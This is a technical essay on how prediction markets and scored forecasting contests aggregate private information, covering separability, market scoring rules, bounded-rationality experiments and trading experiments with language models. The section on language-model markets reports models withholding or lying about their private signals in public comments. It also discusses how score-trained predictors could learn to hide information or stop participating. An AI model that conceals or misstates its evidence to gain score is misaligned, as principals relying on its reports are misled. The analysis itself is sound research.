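The model has a finite number of risk-neutral traders who share a common prior over a finite number of states. Each trader has a private signal, and all the signals together identify the true state. The traders get infinitely many chances to trade before a fixed closing time, at shorter and shorter intervals. The money comes either from noise traders, as in Kyle's model, or from a market scoring rule. If the security is separable, its price converges in every equilibrium to its expected value given the pooled signals, even though every trader acts strategically. If the security is not separable,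 the price fails to converge to that value for some common prior and some equilibrium.

A security $X$ is non-separable if a price $v$ and a probability distribution over the states exist such that

$$E[X\mid \text{trader } i\text{'s signal}]=v$$

for every trader $i$ and every signal that could occur, even though $X$ differs from $v$ in some state that could occur. At that price, nobody's private information gives them a reason to object, and yet the price may be wrong. A security is separable if no such price exists.

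The proof considers an outside observer who knows the traders' strategies and sees every price. Because the observer is Bayesian, their probabilities must eventually converge. Suppose they converge while the security's value is still uncertain. If the security is separable, some trader then disagrees with the price and, in one late round after another, could expect at least a fixed minimum profit from correcting it. But the market scoring rule's total payout is limited, so the profit any trader can expect from waiting shrinks towards zero. Eventually the trader does better by correcting the price, which contradicts the assumption that no trader wanted to. The proof with noise traders is longer but uses the same principle.

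The theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Ostrovsky proves existence separately for a version of the noise-trader market in which traders choose from a limited set of order sizes.

A security that pays 1 only if two bits are both 1 is separable. In every other state, some trader has seen a 0 and knows that the security is worthless. So traders can agree on a price above zero only if those states are ruled out, and then the security is certain to be worth 1. If they agree on a price of zero, the bits cannot both be 1, because then the traders who had seen a 1 would value the security at more than zero.

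*Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) gives a political example of the opposite case, using a security that pays 1 if a candidate wins a presidential election. An Iowa voter knows whether the candidate will win that state's early contest, and an analyst in Washington knows whether the candidate's national result will match the one in Iowa. Together they know whether the candidate will win the presidency. But if all four combinations of their information are equally likely, each values the security at 0.50, like the players with the matching coins.

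An earlier draft of Ostrovsky's paper contains a test that covers both cases. A security is separable if, for every price $v$, each signal can be given a number so that the traders' numbers add up to more than zero in every state where the security is worth more than $v$, and to less than zero in every state where it is worth less. For the two bits, giving +1 to a 1 and −3 to a 0 works at any price between 0 and 1. No numbers work for the matching coins at these prices, because the totals for heads–heads and tails–tails would both have to be positive and the totals for heads–tails and tails–heads both negative, but each pair of totals adds up the same four numbers.

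The test also shows that the ship question is separable. When the signals' errors are independent given the outcome, the log-odds given all the evidence are a sum with one term per signal. The pooled probability rises with that sum, and the draft proves that any security whose value is an increasing function of such a sum is separable. The same holds for any number of predictors with independent errors.

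With two traders, it is enough that good news always raises the security's value, but the draft has a counterexample with three. Each trader sees a number from 1 to 3, and the security is worth −1 if the numbers add up to less than 6 and 1 if they add up to more. When the total is exactly 6, the value depends on who saw which number. It is −1 for the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, and 1 for the three reverse orders. If only those six orders are possible and they are equally likely, every trader expects a value of zero after seeing any number.

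Even when separability fails, the price may not get stuck under the traders' actual prior. Slightly biased coins broke the deadlock for honest traders, though the draft leaves open whether they would for strategic ones. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, find that a small change in what traders know can destroy separability. But when traders can buy further signals in every round, nearly all securities aggregate information once those signals are cheap enough. An AI predictor that can look things up between reports may be in the same position as these traders.

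The result also depends on traders being able to put exact probabilities on what they don't know. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, show that separable securities can fail to aggregate information if some traders have imprecise beliefs and avoid bets whose odds are unclear to them. In that case, the opening price set by an uninformed market maker affects how much information comes out. They confirmed both points in an experiment.

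### Asking more than one question

A principal with a non-separable question can ask other questions alongside it. In the election example, Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan add a security on the Iowa result. The voter's trade moves its price, and the analyst infers the result from the new price before trading in the security on the presidency. This works even if neither trader's information is useful by itself for answering the principal's question.

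Their paper shows that a market with a security for every possible state always brings out all the information, whatever the traders have seen, but such a market soon becomes unmanageable. Guaranteeing this for just a single event, whatever the pattern of signals, can still take almost half as many securities as there are states. With ten yes-or-no facts there are 1,024 states, and an event that covers half of them needs at least 511 securities.

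If the principal knows what kinds of signal the traders have, one security is enough. The principal assigns each possible signal a different power of ten, and the security pays the sum of the values for the signals that occurred. For the two coins, the values could be 1 for A's heads, 10 for A's tails, 100 for B's heads and 1,000 for B's tails. A final price of 101 then means that both coins landed heads. But the principal must eventually be able to check what the signals were, which is easy for a storm or an engine fault and much harder for a predictor's private reasoning.

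Under the logarithmic rule, a market on every combination of several events has an expected cost no higher than separate markets on the events themselves (Hanson 2007). For example, with $b=100$, a market on all four combinations of two coin flips can cost at most 139, the same as two separate markets on the coins, and its prices can reveal how both coins landed. A market only on whether the coins match can cost at most 69, but it may reveal nothing.

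### A weak predictor in the contest

A developer that scores AI predictors against each other can create its own noise trader by entering a deliberately weak predictor. The simplest kind always reports the prior. All the scores still add up to zero, but the informed predictors now share what the weak one loses.

Suppose two predictors each have a signal that is right 80% of the time, and they send sealed reports under the log score in bits. If they are the only contestants, each expects to score zero. If a third contestant always forecasts 50%, the two informed predictors expect +0.14 each and the third expects −0.28. Participating is then worthwhile for an informed predictor if research and other costs total less than 0.14.

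Adding constant forecasts works less well when the predictors are unequal. If A's signal is right 80% of the time and B's 60%, B still expects to lose 0.11 bits after the developer adds one constant forecast, because half of B's comparison is with A. The developer would need to add nine constant forecasts for B to expect a gain, so a fixed payment to B would be simpler.

When reports are public and sequential, constant forecasts also weaken the motive for hiding. With $m$ constant forecasts and one informed rival, that rival makes up only $1/(m+1)$ of the comparison. If predictor 2 knows which plan predictor 1 is following, predictor 1 does better by disclosing its signal $S_1$ than by repeating the prior when

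$$I(S_1;Y)>\frac{1}{m+1}\,I(S_1;Y\mid S_2).$$

The left side is what the signal adds to predictor 1's own score. The right side is what it adds to the rival's score, multiplied by the rival's weight. Here are predictor 1's expected scores in the two examples from the sequential contest:

| Constant forecasts | Two 80% signals: honest | Two 80% signals: silent | Both bits must be 1: honest | Both bits must be 1: silent |
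|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.18 | −0.28 | −0.50 | −0.31 |
| 1 | +0.05 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.04 | −0.10 |

In the two-bit example, one constant forecast is enough to make disclosure better than silence, and with two constant forecasts predictor 1 expects a gain. Bluffing is harder to remove. Under the Brier score, the lie described earlier breaks even with one constant forecast and loses about 0.08 with two. Under the log score, a lie that leads a rival to give 0% to the true outcome remains profitable however small the rival's weight, unless the principal limits how extreme forecasts can be. Constant forecasts change nothing in the matching-coins example, because an honest report of 50% discloses nothing.

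A weak predictor loses money to better-informed rivals, as Kyle's noise traders do, but it does not hide their information. Kyle's market makers see only the total of all orders, so they cannot separate the insider's order from the noise, whereas predictors that see every report can ignore the weak one. The principal could hide the informed reports by showing predictors only a blurred average and keeping the individual reports for itself. It would lose no information this way, unlike the public in a financial market, who see only the price. Fully sealing the reports would hide even the average from predictors.

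The developer spends no money when the weak predictor loses score in training, but the predictor does have to stay weak. If the developer trained it on its own score, it would learn to stop losing, or to stop participating if it could. It should still use public information. If everyone knows that an event has a 25% chance and the weak predictor always says 50%, a rival with no private information can outscore it by an average of 0.19 bits per question by saying 25%. The weak predictor's losses would then reward the rival without bringing out any private information.

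### A baseline forecast as the market maker

The developer can instead use a fixed baseline forecast as the opening report of a market scoring rule, or score each predictor separately against it. Separate scoring works with sealed reports and pays predictor $i$ the amount $s(p_i,x)-s(p_0,x)$, where $p_i$ is its report, $p_0$ is the baseline and $x$ is the outcome. The predictor does best by reporting its true posterior, and its expected payment is then never negative as long as the baseline is the common prior. But when predictors have overlapping evidence, the developer pays for it more than once.

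The average cost, in bits, is as follows if the predictors disclose whatever an honest report can disclose:

| Evidence | Each scored against the baseline | Market scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| The same 80% signal twice | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Two independent 80% signals | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Both bits must be 1 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Matching coins | 0 | 0 |

In the two-bit example, the market scoring rule costs the developer more than separate scoring because it pays the last predictor for the combined answer. With separate scoring, the developer has to combine the two reports itself. The maximum cost grows with the number of predictors under separate scoring, but not under a market scoring rule. With $b=100$ and a baseline of 50%, ten predictors could cost up to 693 on one question if scored separately, but no more than 69 if they share a market scoring rule.

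With either noise traders or subsidies, the predictors' scores no longer sum to zero, and a predictor can again gain from making events easier to forecast. This matters once its predictions influence what the principal does.

If participation is compulsory, the predictors can fund the market scoring rule themselves. The principal pays them as usual and then charges each of the $n$ predictors an equal share of the total bill. Predictor $i$ ends with

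$$\text{its own improvements}-\frac1n\bigl[s(p_T,x)-s(p_0,x)\bigr],$$

and the scores add up to zero. The last predictor to report still does best by being honest, because it keeps $1-1/n$ of any improvement that it makes. When two predictors report once each, the one that goes first faces exactly the same incentives as in a contest with one constant forecast, so its expected scores are those in the middle row of the earlier table.

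Ostrovsky's theorem does not automatically apply to this version. Its proof relies on a trader being able to correct the price, keep the profit and ignore whatever happens next. A predictor charged a share of the subsidy is also charged for the improvements that its disclosure lets others make, and when signals are complementary, this charge can exceed what it earns. The charge also fails when predictors can choose whether to take part. With two signals that are each 80% accurate, the predictor that reports second would expect to lose 0.05 bits and would stay out.

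The results on what a question can reveal depend less on the money. Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan prove that separability is also necessary and sufficient to guarantee that traders pool their information when they report honestly at every turn without thinking ahead. These traders need only finitely many rounds. A principal that gets honest public reports another way would still have to avoid non-separable questions, or ask about the parts as well as the whole.

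## Does bounded rationality bring the information out?

Bounded rationality brings out only part of the information. People who reason imperfectly bet even when the no-trade theorems imply that they shouldn't, and their bets reveal some of what they know. But someone who bets because they overlook what the other side knows may also ignore the information in the other side's price or forecast, and then nobody combines the two sides' evidence.

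Bounded rationality means reasoning with limited attention, foresight or computing power. A predictor may ignore what its rival's choices reveal, think only a few steps ahead, or run out of time before it finishes reasoning. Predictors may also start from different priors, which need not be a mistake. Each of these can restore betting, but some bring out more private information than others.

### Ignoring what other people's choices reveal

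Economists call traders cursed if they neglect the link between other people's actions and those people's private information. In the ship example, if A and B were both cursed, they would see each other's forecasts of 80% and 60%, keep their own, and both expect to gain from the contest.

Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos (2017), in *Financial Markets where Traders Neglect the Informational Content of Prices*, work out what such traders do to a price. In the simplest version of their model, $N$ traders have equally precise signals about an asset, with independent errors, and no other reason to trade. A parameter $\chi$ runs from 0, for traders who infer everything they can from the price, to 1, for traders who infer nothing. At $\chi=0$ the price is right given all the signals, and nobody trades. At any higher value people trade, and the price moves too little. Dividing the model's price response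 by the response with rational traders gives the fraction of the justified movement that actually happens:

$$1-\chi\cdot\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{\tau_0}{\tau_0+\tau_s}.$$

Here $\tau_0$ is the precision of the prior (one divided by its variance) and $\tau_s$ is the precision of each signal. If the two are equal and the traders are fully cursed, the price moves 75% as far as it should with two traders, 55% with ten and just over 50% with a hundred. The price falls short because it averages the traders' estimates, and each trader moves from the prior only as far as their own signal justifies. A principal who averages honest reports ends up too close to the prior for the same reason.

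The price still equals the prior mean plus a fixed multiple of the sum of the signals. An outsider who knows the multiple can divide it out and recover the estimate that all the signals support. So in this model cursed trading discloses all the private information, and only someone who takes the price at face value gets the wrong estimate. The decoding is easy because the traders are all alike. In a market that mixes cursed and rational traders, the cursed traders' signals influence the price more, because rational traders learn from cursed ones but fully cursed traders learn from nobody.

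Overconfident traders also bet, because they exaggerate how precise their own signal is, even though they read the price correctly. In a large market this produces little trade per person, since even an overconfident trader knows that the price reflects far more evidence than one signal. Cursed traders, by contrast, trade more per person as the market grows. Eyster and colleagues show that publishing every signal would distinguish the two. Cursed traders would stop trading because they would have no hidden information left to overlook, while overconfident traders would continue because they disagree about how precise the signals are. A developer could run the same test on AI predictors by giving each one its rivals' evidence and checking whether their forecasts converge.

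### Reasoning a few steps ahead

Level-k models describe people who reason about their opponents but stop after a few steps. A zero-step player chooses at random, a one-step player best responds to a zero-step player, a two-step player best responds to a one-step player, and so on. In the earlier four-state bet, where refusals unravelled, the number of steps determines who bets and what a bystander can infer. The table assumes that both players take the same number of steps and that the bystander knows this number.

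| Steps | Player 1 accepts in | Player 2 accepts in | Bet goes ahead in | What a bystander learns from whether it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | b, c, d | b, c, d | 0.81 bits |
| 2 | c, d | b, c, d | c, d | 1.00 bits |
| 3 | c, d | d | d | 0.81 bits |
| 4 or more | none | d | none | 0 |

Identifying the state takes 2 bits, and even the most revealing case provides only 1. Beyond two steps, further thinking by the players reveals less information. A bystander who doesn't know how many steps the players take learns even less, because a completed bet then rules out only state a. The players also have a reason to think harder, because with three steps, player 1 loses 16 every time a bet goes ahead.

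### Starting from different priors

Predictors with different priors can bet without making a mistake, unless one accepts Harsanyi's case for a common prior. But different priors don't always lead to trade. *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris, 1994) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the no-trade result to hold when priors differ.

Even when bounded rationality does lead to a bet, an informative signal may stay hidden. Suppose A's prior that the ship will be on time is 90%, and somebody offers A an even-money bet that it will be. Good weather data would raise A's probability to 97%, and bad data would lower it to 69%. A would accept either way, so its acceptance reveals nothing about the weather.

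A reader can tell the two cases apart from a probability report only if they know A's prior. Otherwise, a report of 80% could come from a predictor that started at 50% and saw good weather or from one that started at 94% and saw bad weather. With AI predictors, the principal can resolve this ambiguity by asking for a scored, sealed forecast before handing over the private data and another one afterwards. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the strength of the evidence, which is 4 to 1 for good weather whatever the prior was.

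### Running out of time to think

Perfect Bayesian reasoning can take an enormous amount of computation, which could lead real agents to give up and go on disagreeing. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2005) showed that the number of messages two honest people with a common prior need to exchange before they roughly agree does not depend on how much they know.

The Brier score gives a short version of the argument. Suppose A announces a posterior $p$, and B, having heard it, moves to $q$. B has taken A's announcement into account and added its own evidence, so $q$ is the better forecast on average, and its expected Brier score is higher by the mean of $(q-p)^2$. If the two numbers still differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, this gain is at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$. B then announces $q$, and the same holds for A's reply. Starting from a prior of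 50%, even perfect knowledge raises the expected score only from 0.75 to 1, so the number of such messages is at most

$$\frac{0.25}{\delta\varepsilon^2}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, the two need at most 250 messages to reach a point where their estimates are within 10 percentage points of each other with a probability of at least 90%.

Aaronson also gave a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate such a conversation, although its running time grows exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks. So predictors that stop early may still have differences to bet on, but a shortage of messages does not readily explain large and lasting disagreement.

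Agreement still doesn't guarantee that the principal gets the pooled information, as the coin-toss example showed. The argument also assumes that the speakers are honest, and in a zero-sum contest they may not be.

### Betting games in the laboratory

Sonsino, Erev and Gilat (2002), in *On Rationality, Learning and Zero-Sum Betting*, had people play a four-state betting game of the kind in the table. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, report that in the early rounds around 20% of those in player 2's position bet when they were certain to lose, and around 20% refused when they were certain to win. Misjudging an opponent cannot explain these mistakes, but the low stakes, only about 2.4 US cents a decision in most versions, may explain some of them. When Søvik (2004) repeated the study with higher stakes and other changes,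 people bet much less and seemed to reason two to four steps ahead.

Rogers and colleagues ran a version with 74 students over 25 rounds. They worried that people might bet for excitement, so they had anyone who declined to bet play another uncertain game with an average payoff of 36 points, close to the average payoff from betting. Players who knew the state now made the right choice about 95% of the time. But those in player 2's position who knew only that the state was b or c still bet about 45% of the time, although the theory predicts no betting. This mistake cost them less than a cent on average.

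They then fitted a model in which each player expects a mixture of opponents who all think fewer steps ahead than the player does. The estimated average was about three steps, and it rose by only about 0.4 over the session when they let it change. A model in which players both underestimate their opponents and make random errors fitted the choices better than a model with only one of these features.

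Shallow reasoning doesn't fully explain losing bets either. In *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting*, Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues studied games in which the players as a group lose money on average, and found high rates of betting even where limited reasoning and loss aversion together predict none.

### Do the bets disclose anything?

Players in these games can only answer yes or no. In *No Trade*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2007) let people set prices, so we can see how much of a private signal the prices reveal. They had 86 students trade in pairs for 20 rounds. The seller and the buyer each saw a number between 0 and 100, and the asset was worth the average, the lower or the higher of the two numbers, depending on the session. Trade was common in every version, and the published paper, *No trade* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2011), gives a range of 19% to 35%.

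The sessions in which the asset was worth the higher number are the most informative about disclosure. A rational seller in those sessions always asks for 100, whatever number they have seen, so the price reveals nothing about that number. The students asked for 100 only 8% of the time. Their asking prices rose by about 0.4 for each extra point in their own number, and that number accounted for 33% to 43% of the variation in prices. Because of their mistakes, the students' prices revealed some private information that rational sellers would have hidden.

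Sellers in these sessions lost between 2 and 3 points a round on average, because buyers accepted mainly when their own number was high. If buyers had accepted every offer, sellers would have gained between 8 and 12 points. Carrillo and Palfrey found that a model with cursed traders matched behaviour reasonably well when the seller made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They saw no clear sign that anyone learned from the losses.

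Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2008), in *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, gave people longer and did see learning. An asset's value was the sum of two clues and some random noise. The students first spent 30 rounds predicting the value from the clues, so that they could work out the relationship for themselves. In the next 30 rounds each student saw one clue and posted a price for buying and a price for selling, which applied to four opponents who had seen the other clue. Here is the share of pairs that traded:

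| Version | First five rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, little noise | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Little noise, 5 pence bonus to each side of a trade | 35.0% | 30.7% |
| Zero-sum, more noise | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| More noise, everyone sees both clues | 12.5% | 10.7% |

People became more cautious mainly because they lost money. In the zero-sum version with little noise, students set a gap between their buying and selling prices that was almost 10 pence wider just after a loss than after a round without trading. Noise slowed this change, probably because it made bad judgement harder to tell from bad luck. The last row shows that some trade had nothing to do with private information. Angrisani and colleagues suggest that people disagreed about how the clues related to the value, experimented, or were bored.

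Carrillo and Palfrey may have stopped too soon to see the same decline. In the zero-sum market with little noise, pairs still traded 19% of the time in rounds 11 to 20, and the rate fell to 11% only in the last ten rounds.

### How much gets into the price?

As trade declined in that market, prices barely improved. The average gap between the price and the best estimate from both clues was 8.4 pence in the first ten rounds and 7.8 in the last ten. When the two clues together justified moving away from the average value of 50 pence, the price moved only about half as far. Cursed traders would also move the price too little. But Angrisani and colleagues checked whether correcting for this bias would recover the pooled estimate, and found that it would not do so fully. Such a correction works in the model of Eyster and colleagues but fails with real people, whose pricing is noisier and more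 varied.

Other markets have done better. In the experiments in Plott and Sunder's *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988), traders held partial clues that together identified the true state, and could post or accept offers at any time. Prices came to reflect the pooled information when all the traders valued the asset alike, and also when they could trade a separate security for each state, but not when there was only one security and it was worth different amounts to different traders. Angrisani and colleagues note that the number of trades fell in later rounds of the markets where everyone valued the asset alike, even as prices generally converged to the right value. So people can learn from each other's offers without trading much, as Milgrom and Stokey's revealing prices would suggest, but whether they do depends on what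 they can trade and how.

Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?*, give a better idea of what is typical. Across 664 experimental markets, prices reflected nearly all the public information but less than half of the private information. Cursed trading would produce a similar imbalance. In the model of Eyster and colleagues, private signals affect the price too little and a public signal too much, because traders who ignore each other's evidence put more weight on the evidence they do use. A principal who reads only the price would then get mostly public information.

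### Careless speakers and careless listeners

The effect of these mistakes on a zero-sum contest depends on which predictor makes them. When reports are public and sequential, predictor 1 hides its signal because it expects predictor 2 to learn from its report. If predictor 1 overlooks this, it will report its posterior, which helps the principal. But the principal also needs predictor 2 to learn from that report, and a cursed predictor 2 won't.

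The example in which an event happens only if two private bits are both 1 shows both effects. These are the bits of uncertainty left for a principal who uses only the last report, if predictor 1 chooses between honesty and silence:

| | Predictor 2 learns from the report | Predictor 2 ignores the report |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 doesn't expect its rival to learn | 0 | 0.50 |
| Predictor 1 expects its rival to learn | 0.50 | 0.50 |

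Only the pairing of a careless speaker with a careful listener brings out all the private information. If both predictors are careless, the principal can still get the full answer by combining their two honest reports itself. Sealed reports also bring out all the information, without relying on either predictor to be careless.

Training would probably remove the useful mistake. In this example, if predictor 2 learns from predictor 1's report, predictor 1 loses less by staying silent than by being honest, so training on the score favours silence. Predictor 2 also learns to use whatever predictor 1 discloses, because that raises its own score. Both therefore move towards the bottom left cell of the table, where predictor 1's signal is lost. Much the same happened within 30 rounds to the students in the zero-sum market with little noise, who learned from their losses to trade less but did not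 make their prices much more accurate.

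## What happens when language models with private information trade or wager?

Language models act on private information when they trade or wager, but they often fail to work out what other traders know. In the largest experiment, most markets reached the right answer when each trader only had to interpret one rival's trade. Few did when a trader also had to consider how one rival had interpreted another's trade. In all the main experiments, the organiser could end up adding money, so none tests pure zero-sum scoring.

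### A market of three language models

Galanis ran 4,076 small prediction markets in 2026, each with three language models as traders. They traded on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million, which depended on whether its sales had passed 1 million in countries A, B and C. Sales in each country had an independent 50% chance of passing that mark. The models knew these odds, how sales determined the answer, and which countries each trader had data on.

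The models took turns trading in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. On each turn, a model could buy or sell shares or do nothing. It could also write a private note for its own later use and, in half of the set-ups, post a public comment. A market scoring rule set the prices, so the organiser subsidised the market and the contest was not zero-sum. The prompt listed how far various trades would move the price, so that weak arithmetic would not stop a model from acting on its beliefs.

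| Question | The answer is Yes if | Each trader sees | Actual sales | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two countries passed | One country | All three passed | Yes |
| Medium | All three passed | One country | A and B passed, C did not | No |
| Hard | All three passed | One country | All three passed | Yes |
| Very Hard | Exactly two passed | Two countries | All three passed | No |

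All four questions are separable, so in theory rational traders with enough turns would bring the price to the right answer in every equilibrium.

The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets and used eight models, ranging from small open ones to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. In a second wave of 1,728 markets, the same models received a summary of the first wave's results. In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The next table compares the first wave with the April one. A market counts as right if its final price was within 10 percentage points of the truth, and as badly wrong if it was more than 90 points away.

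| Question | Median probability on the right answer, January | Right, January | Right, April | Badly wrong, January | Badly wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Nearly 100% | 69% | 81% | 6% | 0% |
| Medium | Nearly 100% | 69% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hard | 73% | 44% | 51% | 26% | 19% |
| Very Hard | 50% | 19% | 17% | 30% | 10% |

The perfect April result on the Medium question shows little about whether the models learn from each other's trades, because trader 3 sees that country C fell short and can answer without the others. The Hard question has the same rule, but trader 3 has to learn from the earlier trades that A and B both passed, and even the April models managed this only about half the time. Some of the January successes on it were probably luck. The weakest teams ended near 75% on both the Hard and the Very Hard question, although the right price was 100% for Hard and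 0% for Very Hard.

The results look worse on average than at the median. In January, the mean squared error fell only from 0.274 at the opening price to 0.266 at the final price, because the markets that ended badly wrong offset almost all the gains from the rest. In April, trading cut the error from 0.277 to 0.149.

The markets did not become more accurate with public comments, extra rounds, or an instruction to consider profits in later rounds as well as the current one. The experiment was large enough to detect modest effects of comments and extra rounds on average accuracy, but it could not rule out that the instruction helps on the Hard question.

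### The inference that fails

On the Very Hard question, trader 1 sees countries B and C, trader 2 sees A and C, and trader 3 sees A and B. All three countries passed, so the right answer is No. If each trader moves the price to its own posterior, and all the traders know this, the price should reach the right answer in three steps.

1. Trader 1 sees that B and C passed. The answer is No if A also passed and Yes if it didn't, so trader 1 sets the price at 50%. If B and C had both fallen short, trader 1 would have set it at 0%. Everyone can now rule that case out.
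2. Trader 2 sees that A and C passed but doesn't know about B. It leaves the price at 50%.
3. Trader 3 sees that A and B passed and needs to know about C. If C had fallen short, trader 2 would have concluded from trader 1's price that B must have passed. Trader 2 would then have known that exactly two countries had passed, and would have moved the price to 100%. The price didn't move, so C passed too, and trader 3 should set the price at 0%.

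Trader 3 has to draw a conclusion from a trade that didn't happen, which requires working out how trader 2 understood trader 1. A model that treats the unchanged price as uninformative will stay at 50%. That fits what the stronger models did. In April, 66% of the markets on this question ended within 10 points of 50%, up from 38% in January. The stronger models were confidently wrong less often, but they found the answer no more often.

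Staying near 50% could also be a reasonable response to an unreliable rival. Suppose trader 3 thinks that trader 2, had C fallen short, would have made the necessary inference with probability $r$ and otherwise left the price at 50%. After seeing the price stay at 50%, trader 3 should put the probability of Yes at

$$\frac{1-r}{2-r}.$$

This is 0% if trader 2 is certain to reason correctly and 33% if $r$ is one half. It is 40% or more only if $r$ is at most one third. Final prices alone can't show whether trader 3 missed the inference or doubted that trader 2 would have made it. The market fails in both cases, but the second can happen even when every trader reasons well, if that isn't common knowledge.

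The question is a disguised version of a well-known logic puzzle in which three girls must each work out the colour of her own hat from the others' silence. When Galanis asked the January models about the puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but none seemed to recognise it while trading. People also do poorly on laboratory versions of the puzzle that need more than two steps of reasoning. Language models have improved since April 2026, so the success rates may be out of date.

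Language models can fail to pool what they know even when they have no reason to compete. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks by Li, Naito and Shirado (2025). Each model in a group gets shared information and a private clue, then the group discusses the problem and makes a joint decision. The groups failed in many of the same ways as human groups, which spend more time discussing what everyone already knows than what only one member knows. So if private information stays hidden in a contest, the scoring rule may not be the cause.

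### Guarded comments without a plan

In Galanis's markets, the models' private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments averaged 40. Because a short comment can still reveal a trader's signal, Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether the trader revealed its signal, withheld it or lied about it in each comment. The models withheld their signals or lied about them more often on the three harder questions than on the Easy one.

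The timing of the models' openness suggests that they weren't following a plan. A trader loses nothing by revealing its signal on its last turn. In a six-round market, trader 1 has its last turn in round 4 and trader 2 in round 5, yet neither became much more open then. Openness instead peaked in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which match the three possible market lengths. It rose in round 6 even in nine-round markets, where trader 3 still had another turn and a reason to withhold its signal. The models seem to have learned roughly that secrecy matters less near the end of a market, without working out when their own last turn came.

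The summary in the second wave included the finding that public comments had no effect on accuracy. This summary didn't make the markets more accurate, but it led the models to withhold or misstate signals more often in their public comments. It also widened the gap in length between their private notes and public comments by about 15 words.

This guardedness is weak evidence for the economic argument that predictors hide information because it benefits them. Galanis instructed the models but did not train them on their profits. A model trained on its score over many markets could learn when hiding information benefits it, and might then hide more or less than these models did.

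The models also lost money, an average of £46 each from a starting balance of £1,000, whereas three perfect traders would have earned an average of £25 each. Trader 3 gained £20 on average, while trader 1 lost £58 and trader 2 lost £100. The traders' losses in markets where the final price was badly wrong outweighed their gains elsewhere. The organiser, who was supposed to pay for information, instead took in about £138 per market.

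More capable traders gained mostly at their rivals' expense. Galanis rated the January models from 7 to 46 on a capability index. Each extra point was associated with about £10 more profit for the trader and about £7 less for its two rivals combined, according to the estimates.

### The same questions under zero-sum scoring

In Galanis's three-round markets each trader had one turn, so the market scoring rule gave it every reason to be honest. A zero-sum contest would remove that reason for the first trader. Suppose the three predictors report once each, in public, under a zero-sum log score. The first either reports its posterior or always repeats the prior, and the other two know which plan it is following and report honestly. These are the first predictor's expected scores in bits:

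| Question | Honest | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.56 | −0.34 |
| Medium and Hard | −0.28 | −0.22 |
| Very Hard | −0.50 | −0.33 |

On the Easy question, for example, an honest first report leaves the three predictors with average uncertainties of 0.81, 0.50 and 0 bits. The first predictor's score is then −0.81 plus half of 0.50, or −0.56. If it stays silent, the three uncertainties are 1, 0.81 and 0.50 bits, and its score is −1 plus half of 1.31, or −0.34. On every question, the first predictor scores higher by staying silent. So zero-sum scoring would give it a motive to hide its information, in addition to the reasoning failures that Galanis found.

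Sealed reports would remove that motive, and they would also disclose every signal on the first three questions, but not on the Very Hard question. There, a trader reports 0% if both of the countries it sees fell short and 50% otherwise, so all three traders report 50% if at least two countries passed. Four equally likely cases fit those reports, and the answer is Yes in three of them, so the principal's best estimate is 75%. In the case that Galanis tested, the right answer was No. Perfect reasoners who reported in public would get it right, but sealed reports don't give the principal enough information to do so, however well it combines them. The principal could avoid this problem by also asking about sales in each country.

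*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) uses a design closer to a zero-sum contest. Language models with private signals trade through an order book, a public list of offers to buy and sell. Apart from any interest the market pays on their positions, one trader gains only what another loses. In pilot runs, models told to be cautious about risk rarely traded and put most or all of their money into the alternatives on offer, so the researchers left them out of the main experiment. This is consistent with the worry that predictors will stay out when they can, but these models were following their instructions and may not have reasoned about what their rivals knew.

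### Wagers that track what a model knows

A principal that can't see a model's evidence could let the model show how much it knows by choosing its own stake. Weighted-score wagering is poorly suited to this, because a participant's best wager is either nothing or the maximum. Luo and colleagues designed a mechanism called WALLA that draws out wagers of intermediate size. A participant with report $p_i$ and wager $w_i$ receives

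$$w_i\bigl(s(p_i,x)-b_{-i}-c\,w_i\bigr).$$

Here $s$ is a strictly proper score, $x$ is the outcome and $c$ is a positive constant that the organiser chooses. The benchmark $b_{-i}$ depends only on the other participants' reports and wagers. In one version, the benchmark is their average score, weighted by their wagers.

Anyone who wagers more than zero does best by reporting honestly, as in a compulsory contest with sealed reports, because their report affects only their own score, $s(p_i,x)$.

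To find the best wager, let $D$ be the margin by which the participant expects to beat the benchmark. Its expected payoff is

$$w_iD-c\,w_i^2,$$

which is largest at $w_i=D/(2c)$ if $D$ is positive and at zero otherwise. With $c=0.5$, a participant that expects to beat the benchmark by 0.10 should wager 0.10, for an expected gain of 0.005. If it wagered twice as much, it would expect to gain nothing. The wager therefore tells the principal how large an advantage the participant thinks it has.

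WALLA is not zero-sum. With two participants, the organiser's total payment is

$$(w_1-w_2)(s_1-s_2)-c\,(w_1^2+w_2^2),$$

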